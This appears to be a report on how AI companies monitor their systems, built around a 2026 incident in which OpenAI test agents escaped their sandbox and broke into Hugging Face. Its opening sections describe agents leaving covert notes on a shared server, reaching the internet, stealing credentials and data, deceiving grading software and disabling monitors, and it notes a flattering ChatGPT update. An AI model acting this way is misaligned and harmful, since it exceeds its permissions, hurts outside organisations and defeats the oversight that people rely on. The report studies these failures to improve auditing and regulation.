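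According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run received a task on 8 May that required internet access, which it didn't have. It tried and failed to attack a shared internal server that stored software, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. The agents were supposed to work alone, but others found the notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet from tasks that should have kept them offline.

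Around the same time, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the board.

On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws. They found that agents were using the message board and reaching other parts of the network through the shared server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

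That decision is understandable, because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test is doing something close to what the test asks. The same alert would have looked much worse during a spreadsheet task. The staff investigated and found roughly what was happening, but underestimated how serious it was.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and crashed it. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the server offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. On 6 July they reported the weakness to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board.

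Cyert and March expected problemistic search to stay close to the symptom and stop at the first solution that seems good enough. OpenAI's response fits this well. The staff repaired the symptom, a broken server, and the tests that had broken it resumed within two days. Responders had seen the message board on 27 June, but just over a week later the leaders in charge still hadn't recognized its significance.

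Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face detected the break-in and stopped it without outside help, as the public broadcaster KQED reported, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

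At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's network. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the cybersecurity tool's sensors.

OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what happened next from OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because the attacker had used them. OpenAI therefore realised on 20 July that its own agents were the attacker, and it told the public the next day.

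California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that, by its own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In August, several states had written in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI identified its agents as responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the investigation started with the company's own alert on 19 July.

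These accounts disagree mainly about which events counted as warning signs. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. OpenAI's tool detected the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and the two companies connected the events when they compared credentials. But OpenAI's staff had known since 27 June that agents were using the server to move around the network. If that counts as losing control, OpenAI knew about it more than three weeks before it spoke to Hugging Face about the credentials.

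California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, how many tests it ran, and whether it recorded the cases at the time or found them after July. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

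These are allegations in a lawsuit. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and has cooperated with the Attorney General.

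Lawyers warn companies about records like the late-May observation and the June alert. OpenAI published both itself, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid having a record. But it may have had little choice by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena days earlier and that other states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

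### Where nobody was looking

Responders investigated on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone left an alert unopened for fear of what it would show. The more serious problem was that in some places no alert could have gone off.

AI models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this text and flag anything worrying. OpenAI used this method to monitor the coding agents that its own staff used. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) cites company figures published in March, which show that the system analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months. None triggered the most serious kind of alert, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one that a person had to review. Many of those came from deliberate tests. The system left less than 0.1% of the agents' activity unmonitored,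 according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*.

This coverage was impressive, but it applied to coding agents. OpenAI says in its technical report that its monitoring had historically focused on these rather than on research such as training and testing, where the trouble began. An outsider who read in March that the company monitored over 99.9% of its agents' activity could easily have assumed this included the research agents. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

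OpenAI had also collected the evidence but failed to examine it adequately. When it later reviewed the records, it found that agents had been very open in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. Cheating had become more common during the training runs that produced the main model. OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its search, so these signs would have been harder to find in May.

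None of this shows that monitoring slackened. Research agents apparently had little of this monitoring to begin with, and there is no sign that OpenAI reduced it as the warnings built up. The executives' reply to the two employees comes closest to a decision not to look, but the reason they gave was speed. That suggests an ordinary decision to save time rather than information avoidance, though the emails don't show whether the executives also preferred not to know.

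Five months without a serious alert may also have made people less careful, if managers came to believe that their agents were mostly safe. OpenAI's account contains no direct evidence of such complacency.

Unlike smog, an AI system can also interfere with its own monitoring. Boone notes that the lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The states' letter quotes an earlier press report about tests in which monitoring systems "had been disconnected". If agents that misbehave are also more likely to disable monitoring, records will be less complete just when something is going wrong, even if every employee wants to see them.

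### After the attack became public

OpenAI monitored its models much more closely after July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model. It extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. Staff now respond to severe alerts at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They would now need a good reason to continue a test like the one on 27 June, which went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

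Hugging Face also changed its procedures so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents had first run commands on its servers on a Saturday, so part of the problem may have been thin weekend staffing, which is unrelated to fear of bad news.

OpenAI then began searching old records for other cases. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that by early October the company was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that this count covers only notices sent by 26 September. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in was still the worst case it had found. The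 review could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, puts the cost of the search at over $500,000 a day, or more than $45 million if it lasts three months. It also reports that OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had entered a website of the New South Wales government in Australia in June and gained access to non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI told the state government after a 48-hour review. OpenAI had kept the records all along, so the delay of about three months was almost entirely because it hadn't looked at them sooner.

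OpenAI's review fits problemistic search, in which a problem prompts an organization to look for a solution. It also resembles how investors started checking their accounts again during the 2008 crash. By late July, the break-in was widely known, so OpenAI could no longer protect anyone's feelings or reputation by not looking.

The company also had a practical reason to search, since the agents had left traces on other people's computers, where outsiders could find them. In early September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective published an analysis of about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The agents had been using the wiki to share answers to their tasks.

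SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the posts began on 24 May. Visitors from OpenAI's San Francisco network, who browsed the site as a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI had noticed the problem and dealt with it. But OpenAI did not publicly disclose the episode until after the researchers had published. It explained that it had historically treated such behaviour as a topic for research publications rather than as a security incident. If that is right, the company looked at the evidence and acted on it, but its usual practice did not call for telling the public. It would also have been convenient for OpenAI if the public never found out, and the evidence is consistent with either motive.

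### Flattery, distress and threats in ChatGPT

The other well-known cases at OpenAI involve ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, so they are closer to ordinary monitoring of a deployed system.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in automated tests and in a small trial with users. OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

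This was a failure of interpretation, since the testers had looked for problems and told their colleagues what they found. The favourable numbers made it easy to discount a vague complaint, which fits the idea that people with several measures of performance can choose the most flattering. Monitoring worked better after the release. Staff followed users' reactions, concluded within two days that something was wrong and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

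In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched users' conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, the New York Times reported that November. Before that article appeared, but after earlier reports of users who had lost touch with reality, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of users had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With around 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people. OpenAI had the conversations it needed to produce such an estimate earlier. It may have avoided the question or not thought to ask it.

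In a third case, people at OpenAI did read the conversations. In June 2025, the company's systems flagged a user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence. According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, because it decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. More monitoring would not have helped unless the company had also changed its threshold.

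### Crash reports from Tesla and Cruise

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. In August 2025, it opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

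If Tesla's explanation is correct, this was a technical fault. But a deadline that starts when a company learns of a crash gives the company a reason to put off finding out, and late reports look the same whether the cause is a fault or deliberate delay. To tell the difference, the regulator would need to know when crash data first reached Tesla's computers, when an employee first opened it, and whether serious crashes took longer to report than minor ones.

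On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise employees examined the evidence almost immediately and knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with regulators, they played a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not point out the dragging. The company's first written report to NHTSA also omitted it.

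California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise had a strategic motive for silence, but people at the company knew what had happened, so this was not strategic non-monitoring. The case also shows how badly a company can misjudge the chance of exposure, since regulators could obtain the full video and the injured woman could describe what had happened.

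### What developers publish about their monitoring

AI companies describe some of their monitoring. OpenAI's March figures are unusually informative because they include how much activity the monitoring system did not cover. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on misuse of their models, which usually describe what the users did and how the company responded. In 2024, Anthropic also described Clio, a system that sorts large numbers of conversations into topics without showing analysts the individual chats.

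If a company reports finding half as many cases of misuse this year as last year, there may have been less misuse, or the company may have looked less. Readers can't tell which unless they know how many conversations the company examined. Even OpenAI's March figures cover only one period and one group of agents. To tell whether monitoring had slackened, an outsider would need the same figures every week, along with the number of complaints or other early warnings.

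Published descriptions can also make monitoring look better than it is. In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, judged that this was true of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of its public report.

### Which explanations fit

The table sorts the cases by the step that failed (collecting data, looking at it, interpreting it or telling others) and by the explanation that fits best. Several judgements are uncertain because the companies provided most of the evidence about their own motives.

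| Case | Step that failed | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees' emails about monitoring | Looking | Pressure to release on time; avoidance possible |
| Team's observation in late May 2026 | Telling others inside the company | Unclear |
| Alert of 27 June | Interpreting | Hacking seemed normal in a hacking test; complacency possible |
| Server failure in early July | Interpreting | Problemistic search that stopped too early |
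| Unread reasoning of research agents | Looking | Monitoring focused elsewhere; complacency possible |
| Posts on the German wiki | Telling the public | Habit of treating it as research; strategic motive possible |
| OpenAI's review after July | None | Problemistic search |
| Flattering update, before release | Interpreting | Good scores outweighed a vague warning |
| Flattering update, after release | None | Problemistic search |
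| Distressed ChatGPT users | Looking | Unclear; avoidance possible |
| Violent ChatGPT conversations | Telling the police | High threshold for reporting |
| Tesla's late crash reports | Telling the regulator, perhaps collecting | Technical fault or strategic delay |
| Cruise's account of its crash | Telling the regulator | Strategic silence |

In most of these cases, somebody saw the problem and then misjudged it or didn't tell the right people. The ostrich effect isn't the best explanation for any of them, and we don't know that any of the companies monitored less after a warning than before it. Overload doesn't stand out as a cause either, though the people who handled the June alert may have had many others to handle.

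### Why public cases are a poor sample

These cases became public because something went wrong or an outsider found out, so they are a poor guide to how often companies ignore warnings. Suppose AI companies receive 1,000 warning signs in a year, follow up 950 and ignore 50. If one in ten of the ignored signs leads to a public scandal, there will be five scandals. If only one in 500 of the signs they follow up does, because staff usually fix the fault in time, there will be about two more. Roughly 70% of the public cases would then involve an ignored warning, even though the companies ignored only 5% of the warnings.

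Nobody publishes figures on how often AI companies increase monitoring after a warning sign. One of the few detailed accounts of a follow-up comes from OpenAI, which had seen a model take actions its users didn't want during internal use. OpenAI built a new monitoring system and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In this case, a warning sign clearly led to more monitoring. But companies like to publicise their successes, so a list of follow-ups they chose to describe would overstate how often this happens.

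Public cases are also likely to leave out the ostrich effect. Investigators could reconstruct OpenAI's response to the June alert because someone had opened the alert and made a decision that others could later find. A manager who never opens a summary of complaints may leave no record. If the fault turns out to be harmless, or the victims never connect it with AI, nobody will ask whether the manager looked. The lack of clear cases of the effect in the table is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't occur at AI companies.

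Hindsight adds to the problem, because the staff on call on 27 June did not know which alert would matter. OpenAI's system for monitoring coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or six or seven a day, and none had signalled a disaster. If the cybersecurity team had a similar experience, letting the test continue may have been the usual response to such an alert. Finding out whether attention fell as the signs got worse would require comparing how OpenAI's staff handled alerts in late June and in a quiet month such as March.

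## How could an outsider test whether monitoring slackens?

An outsider would need a company's internal records to compare how its staff handle alerts in bad months and quiet ones. Public databases of AI incidents are much easier to get, but they can't show whether monitoring slackens.

### Why incident counts don't help

Public incident counts are as ambiguous as the misuse figures that companies publish about themselves. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that raw counts combine how often a system causes harm, how much people use it, and how likely someone is to notice and report an incident.

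Closer monitoring can greatly increase the number of recorded cases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people. Nearly all of the rise came from entries that each cover many cases, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A company that examines its logs and publishes the results can therefore look far more dangerous than one that never checked.

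Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the same database with much better records. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. The researchers used each source separately to give every month one of six labels, such as "rapid expansion", based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising. The two labels matched in only 15.3% of months.

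Some labels would match by luck. Given how often each label appeared, chance alone would produce a match in 9.7% of months. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes this into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so the database was almost no help in predicting which phase the California reports would show.

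The choice of labels made the result look somewhat worse. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies reported collisions in every month, so those months could never match. But the monthly counts also had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Public databases probably capture chatbot problems even less well, because a bad conversation, unlike a crash on a public road, may leave no trace outside the company's logs.

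Abraham and colleagues did better when they read the individual reports, which let them identify roughly when the driverless-taxi company Cruise entered and left the California market. They already knew the history, so this wasn't a strict test. And news reports can show that a company has put more cars on the road, but rarely whether its staff have stopped reading alerts.

### The records a test would need

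An outsider would need to know how much people looked, how much there was to look at, and what they expected to find. These records would be enough for a basic test:

- The schedule of planned checks.
- The time at which someone did each check, since people who dread a result may delay instead of skipping it.
- The number of alerts that arrived, and any changes to the threshold for issuing one.
- The hours that reviewers spent on them.
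- A dated record of what the company expected, made before each check.

None of these includes the text of a conversation, so a company could share weekly totals without exposing its users' chats. The schedule may be the hardest to get. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that no standards exist for judging how well an organisation monitors its AI systems, and that it is often unclear what to monitor. Many companies would have to write a schedule before anyone could test whether they keep to it.

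### A worked example

Suppose a bank plans to review a sample of its chatbot's conversations every week. Each Monday, before the review, the product team records whether it expects the reviewers to find a serious fault. After 100 weeks, an auditor compares these forecasts with the review log.

| Forecast | Weeks | Reviews done | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Bad | 20 | 14 | 70% |

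This test uses the bank's internal forecasts the way Mu and colleagues used pollution alerts in their study of air monitors. The bank was 25 percentage points less likely to do the review when its own staff expected bad news.

With only 20 bad weeks, that figure is uncertain. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two shares gives:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 80 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 20) ≈ 0.105

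The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 46 points.

That formula is rough for such small numbers, but the auditor can also check how often chance would produce the same pattern. The bank missed ten reviews, six of them in the 20 bad weeks. If the forecasts made no difference, about two would be expected in those weeks. If the auditor shuffled the forecasts at random among the 100 weeks, six or more of the missed reviews would fall in bad weeks only about once in 250 shuffles.

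Even this overstates the evidence if bad weeks come in runs. The six missed reviews might all fall in one six-week stretch when the only trained reviewer was ill, which would be a single event. Mu and colleagues treated consecutive alert days as one episode, and the auditor should group consecutive bad weeks in a similar way.

The result would show that the bank's records are thinnest when its staff expect trouble, which is worth fixing whatever the cause, but it wouldn't show why. The auditor could learn more by looking at a dull task the same people do each week, such as checking whether the servers have enough capacity. If the completion rate for that task also dropped from 95% to 70% in bad weeks, the staff were probably just busy or absent. If it stayed at 95%, avoidance would become more likely. The auditor could separate dread from legal caution by comparing reviews whose findings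 the bank would have to report to a regulator with equally unpleasant reviews whose findings it wouldn't. A drop in only the reviews with reportable findings would suggest strategic non-monitoring.

The test is also poor at detecting extra effort, because a team that already does 95% of its scheduled reviews can hardly do more of them. The bank might skip six scheduled reviews and run 30 unscheduled searches of the logs instead. The auditor therefore needs to count unscheduled checks too, or they could mistake problemistic search for neglect.

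The auditor would probably miss a small effect. If reviews fell by 9.5%, as Vanguard customers' logins did after market falls, the bank would do about 86% of its reviews instead of 95%. That 9-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. With ten times as many reviews, the margin would shrink to about 5 points and the auditor could detect the drop. The auditor could get that many reviews by combining data from ten teams, as long as the teams don't all skip reviews for the same reason.

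### Telling avoidance from overload

Now suppose that a fault raises the number of monthly alerts from 1,000 to 5,000, and the number that reviewers check rises from 900 to 1,500. Coverage falls from 90% to 30%, and unread alerts rise from 100 to 3,500, even though the reviewers are checking two-thirds more alerts than before. If their hours also rise by about two-thirds, say from 90 to 150, they are overloaded and working harder.

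But overload and avoidance can occur together, so the auditor should also check which alerts the reviewers opened. Suppose the software marked 500 of the 5,000 as severe. Reviewers who picked alerts at random would open about 150 severe ones, and reviewers who started with the worst would open all 500. If they opened only 50, a lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since they found time for 1,450 milder ones. They may have been avoiding bad news, or their manager may have judged them by the number of alerts they cleared, which would encourage them to pick the quick ones.

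Managers can also cause overload by refusing to hire. If the reviewers asked for help in the first week and their manager turned them down, the reviewers weren't avoiding anything, though the manager may have been. An outsider would therefore need to see requests for staff, and the replies, along with the other records.

### Finding out what the company expected

Few companies are likely to write down a weekly forecast like the bank's. A team might also write "ordinary" every week if it knew an auditor would compare its forecasts with its reviews. So an outsider would usually have to use other events to infer what the team expected.

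The dates of product launches are the easiest to find, since companies announce them, and launches often bring trouble. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that online complaints about some AI harms jumped after particular model releases or updates. But a launch brings new users and more alerts, so overload could explain a fall in coverage afterwards too. The staff may also expect the launch to go well.

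A failed internal test is closer to a pollution forecast. It has a date, the staff know the result, and it doesn't by itself give them more messages to handle. But outsiders rarely see these results, and a company that would rather not know can skip the test. A company might also respond to a failure by withdrawing the feature, which leaves less to monitor.

A spike in complaints falls in between. A manager can see the number without reading the complaints, but someone has to deal with them, so the spike creates work as well as dread. A news story can also cause a spike even if the product hasn't changed.

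Since each signal has a different weakness, the auditor should try all of them. If reviews became less frequent after failed tests but not after busy, successful launches, workload would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### What users can report

Zou measured air pollution with satellite data, which local governments didn't control. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be reports that users send to someone other than the company that runs it.

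*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a bad experience and the organiser looks for patterns across the reports. The proposal is modelled on the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines, where officials look for problems that turn up unusually often after a particular vaccine. Dai and colleagues know of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI.

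The developer, a deployer or an outside body could run a reporting system. Developers know the most about their own systems and can fix them, but they can also ignore the reports. An outside body is more independent but has less information, and often can't count on lasting funding. Deployers may be a good compromise. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments and found types of error that might endanger patients.

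In the meantime, researchers can use what people post online. Rowe and colleagues collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about AI harms. When they checked a sample of the selected posts, about three in ten weren't about AI harms. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general public. These differences matter less if an auditor compares one product's posts from week to week, since the same kinds of people are probably posting each time.

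Public posts can reveal a problem before a company starts looking for it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which Dai and colleagues cite, analyzes a large Reddit forum. It reports that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone could have spotted the growth almost as it happened, so it gives a rough date from which OpenAI could have known that signs of distress were worth searching for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were still not searching conversations for those signs. The lack of searches isn't evidence that monitoring slackened, because they hadn't been searching earlier either.

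Examples of some problems also spread online more easily than others. Dai and colleagues think OpenAI quickly withdrew the update that made its model flatter users partly because examples were funny or alarming enough to go viral on Twitter. Reports of users who had developed delusions appeared on Reddit around the same time but had less effect.

The auditor in the bank example could use such reports to check whether the skipped weeks really were bad. Because a successful review leads to repairs, which reduce later complaints, the auditor would need to compare complaints from the days before each scheduled review. If there were more complaints before the reviews the bank skipped than before those it carried out, monitoring had slackened when problems were likely, regardless of what the product team wrote on Monday.

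### Who could get the records

The developer already has most of the records and could run the test cheaply, but it has little reason to publish a bad result. A deployer can test its own reviewers but usually can't observe the developer's reviewers. An outside evaluator could ask developers for weekly totals, though those that agree may be the ones that expect to do well.

Paying an outsider to do the monitoring doesn't guarantee independence. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studied a reform in China that transferred air-monitoring stations from local governments to private firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then began to buy more from the firms that monitored them. According to the paper's slides, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6% after a firm won a contract from the local government it monitored, while satellite measurements didn't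 change. An AI auditor that hopes to sell other services to the company it audits could face a similar temptation.

Governments could collect the records, if they have the legal power. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, want them to gather data on how people use AI systems and on the incidents that result. Weekly counts of planned and completed checks would be a small addition to that data and would let a government test hundreds of deployers instead of a handful of developers. The government would then need to correct for false alarms, as Mu and colleagues did.

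The tester should first ask for records from before the company knew about the test, because staff who know their reviews are being counted can open every file on time without reading any of them.

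## Do mandatory reporting schedules keep companies looking?

AI companies can refuse to show outsiders their monitoring records, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require them to report certain problems. Many of these reporting duties begin when a company learns of an incident. Others apply on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

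A company that never checks its logs will learn of few incidents, so a rule that requires reports only after the company learns of an incident may never apply. A quarterly report is due whether or not the company has found any. The AI laws are too new to show how much fixed deadlines help, and the best evidence comes from reports on medical devices, drugs and company earnings.

### What the laws require

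California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model has no duties under the law.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models.

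New York and Illinois adopted most of this with shorter deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White call this a marked departure from California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours. Both states require summaries every three months. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), Illinois is the first state to require AI developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance.

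The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of making companies disclose what they know, but it doesn't settle how to make them look for problems they don't yet know about.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a loan. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Signatories have five days to report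 a serious cybersecurity breach. They also agree to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the Act normally gives the developer up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less if somebody has died. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that if a deployer can't reach the developer within 24 hours, the developer's duties pass to the deployer. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as the system is in use, even when no incident is known. It is the only one of these laws that directly requires companies to look for problems, although each company writes its own monitoring plan.

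The EU rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. As amended, the European Union's *Article 113* does not appear to postpone Articles 72 and 73 themselves. But it does postpone the sections that determine which systems are high-risk, so Articles 72 and 73 can have little effect before the new dates.

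| Law | Event-triggered duty | Fixed-schedule duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Summary of internal-use risk every three months | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same, unless the state agrees to another schedule | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
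| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Safety report updated every six months under the code | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Up to 15 days, depending on the harm | None, but continuous monitoring | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### When the deadline starts to run

Suppose a developer's software flags a conversation on 1 March 2027, an engineer reads it on 4 March, and the company concludes on 20 March that it was a critical safety incident. In California, the report is due on 19 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when the engineer read the conversation, or on 4 April if it did so when the company reached its conclusion. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the report is due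 on 7 March if the engineer had learned enough on 4 March.

New York and Illinois have therefore made it harder for a company to gain time by postponing the meeting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for medical devices, where a manufacturer generally counts as aware of an event as soon as any employee is.

But if the engineer never opens the flagged conversation, the deadline may not start in any of the three states. A court might decide that the company knew because its software flagged the conversation, but it couldn't use that reasoning if the company never ran the software. In California, a large developer that finds an incident and hides it risks a fine of up to $1 million, while one that never finds the incident hasn't broken the duty to report. This adds to the disadvantages of knowing about a problem, which can already leave a company better off not knowing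 and are one reason economists expect disclosure duties to discourage testing.

The fine is also small. At the reported cost, the maximum would pay for less than two days of OpenAI's search of its old records after the Hugging Face break-in. New York can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

SB 53 addresses the problem indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine them for not following it. A developer that promised to check its logs weekly and then stopped would be breaking the law even if it never found an incident. But the developer writes the plan, and a commitment only to "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to break.

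### Why SB 53 missed the OpenAI break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The California Legislature had defined a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
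- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

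Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in, and there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion. The deception clause is the closest fit, because OpenAI's records showed agents trying to deceive the software that graded them. But the clause applies only if this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

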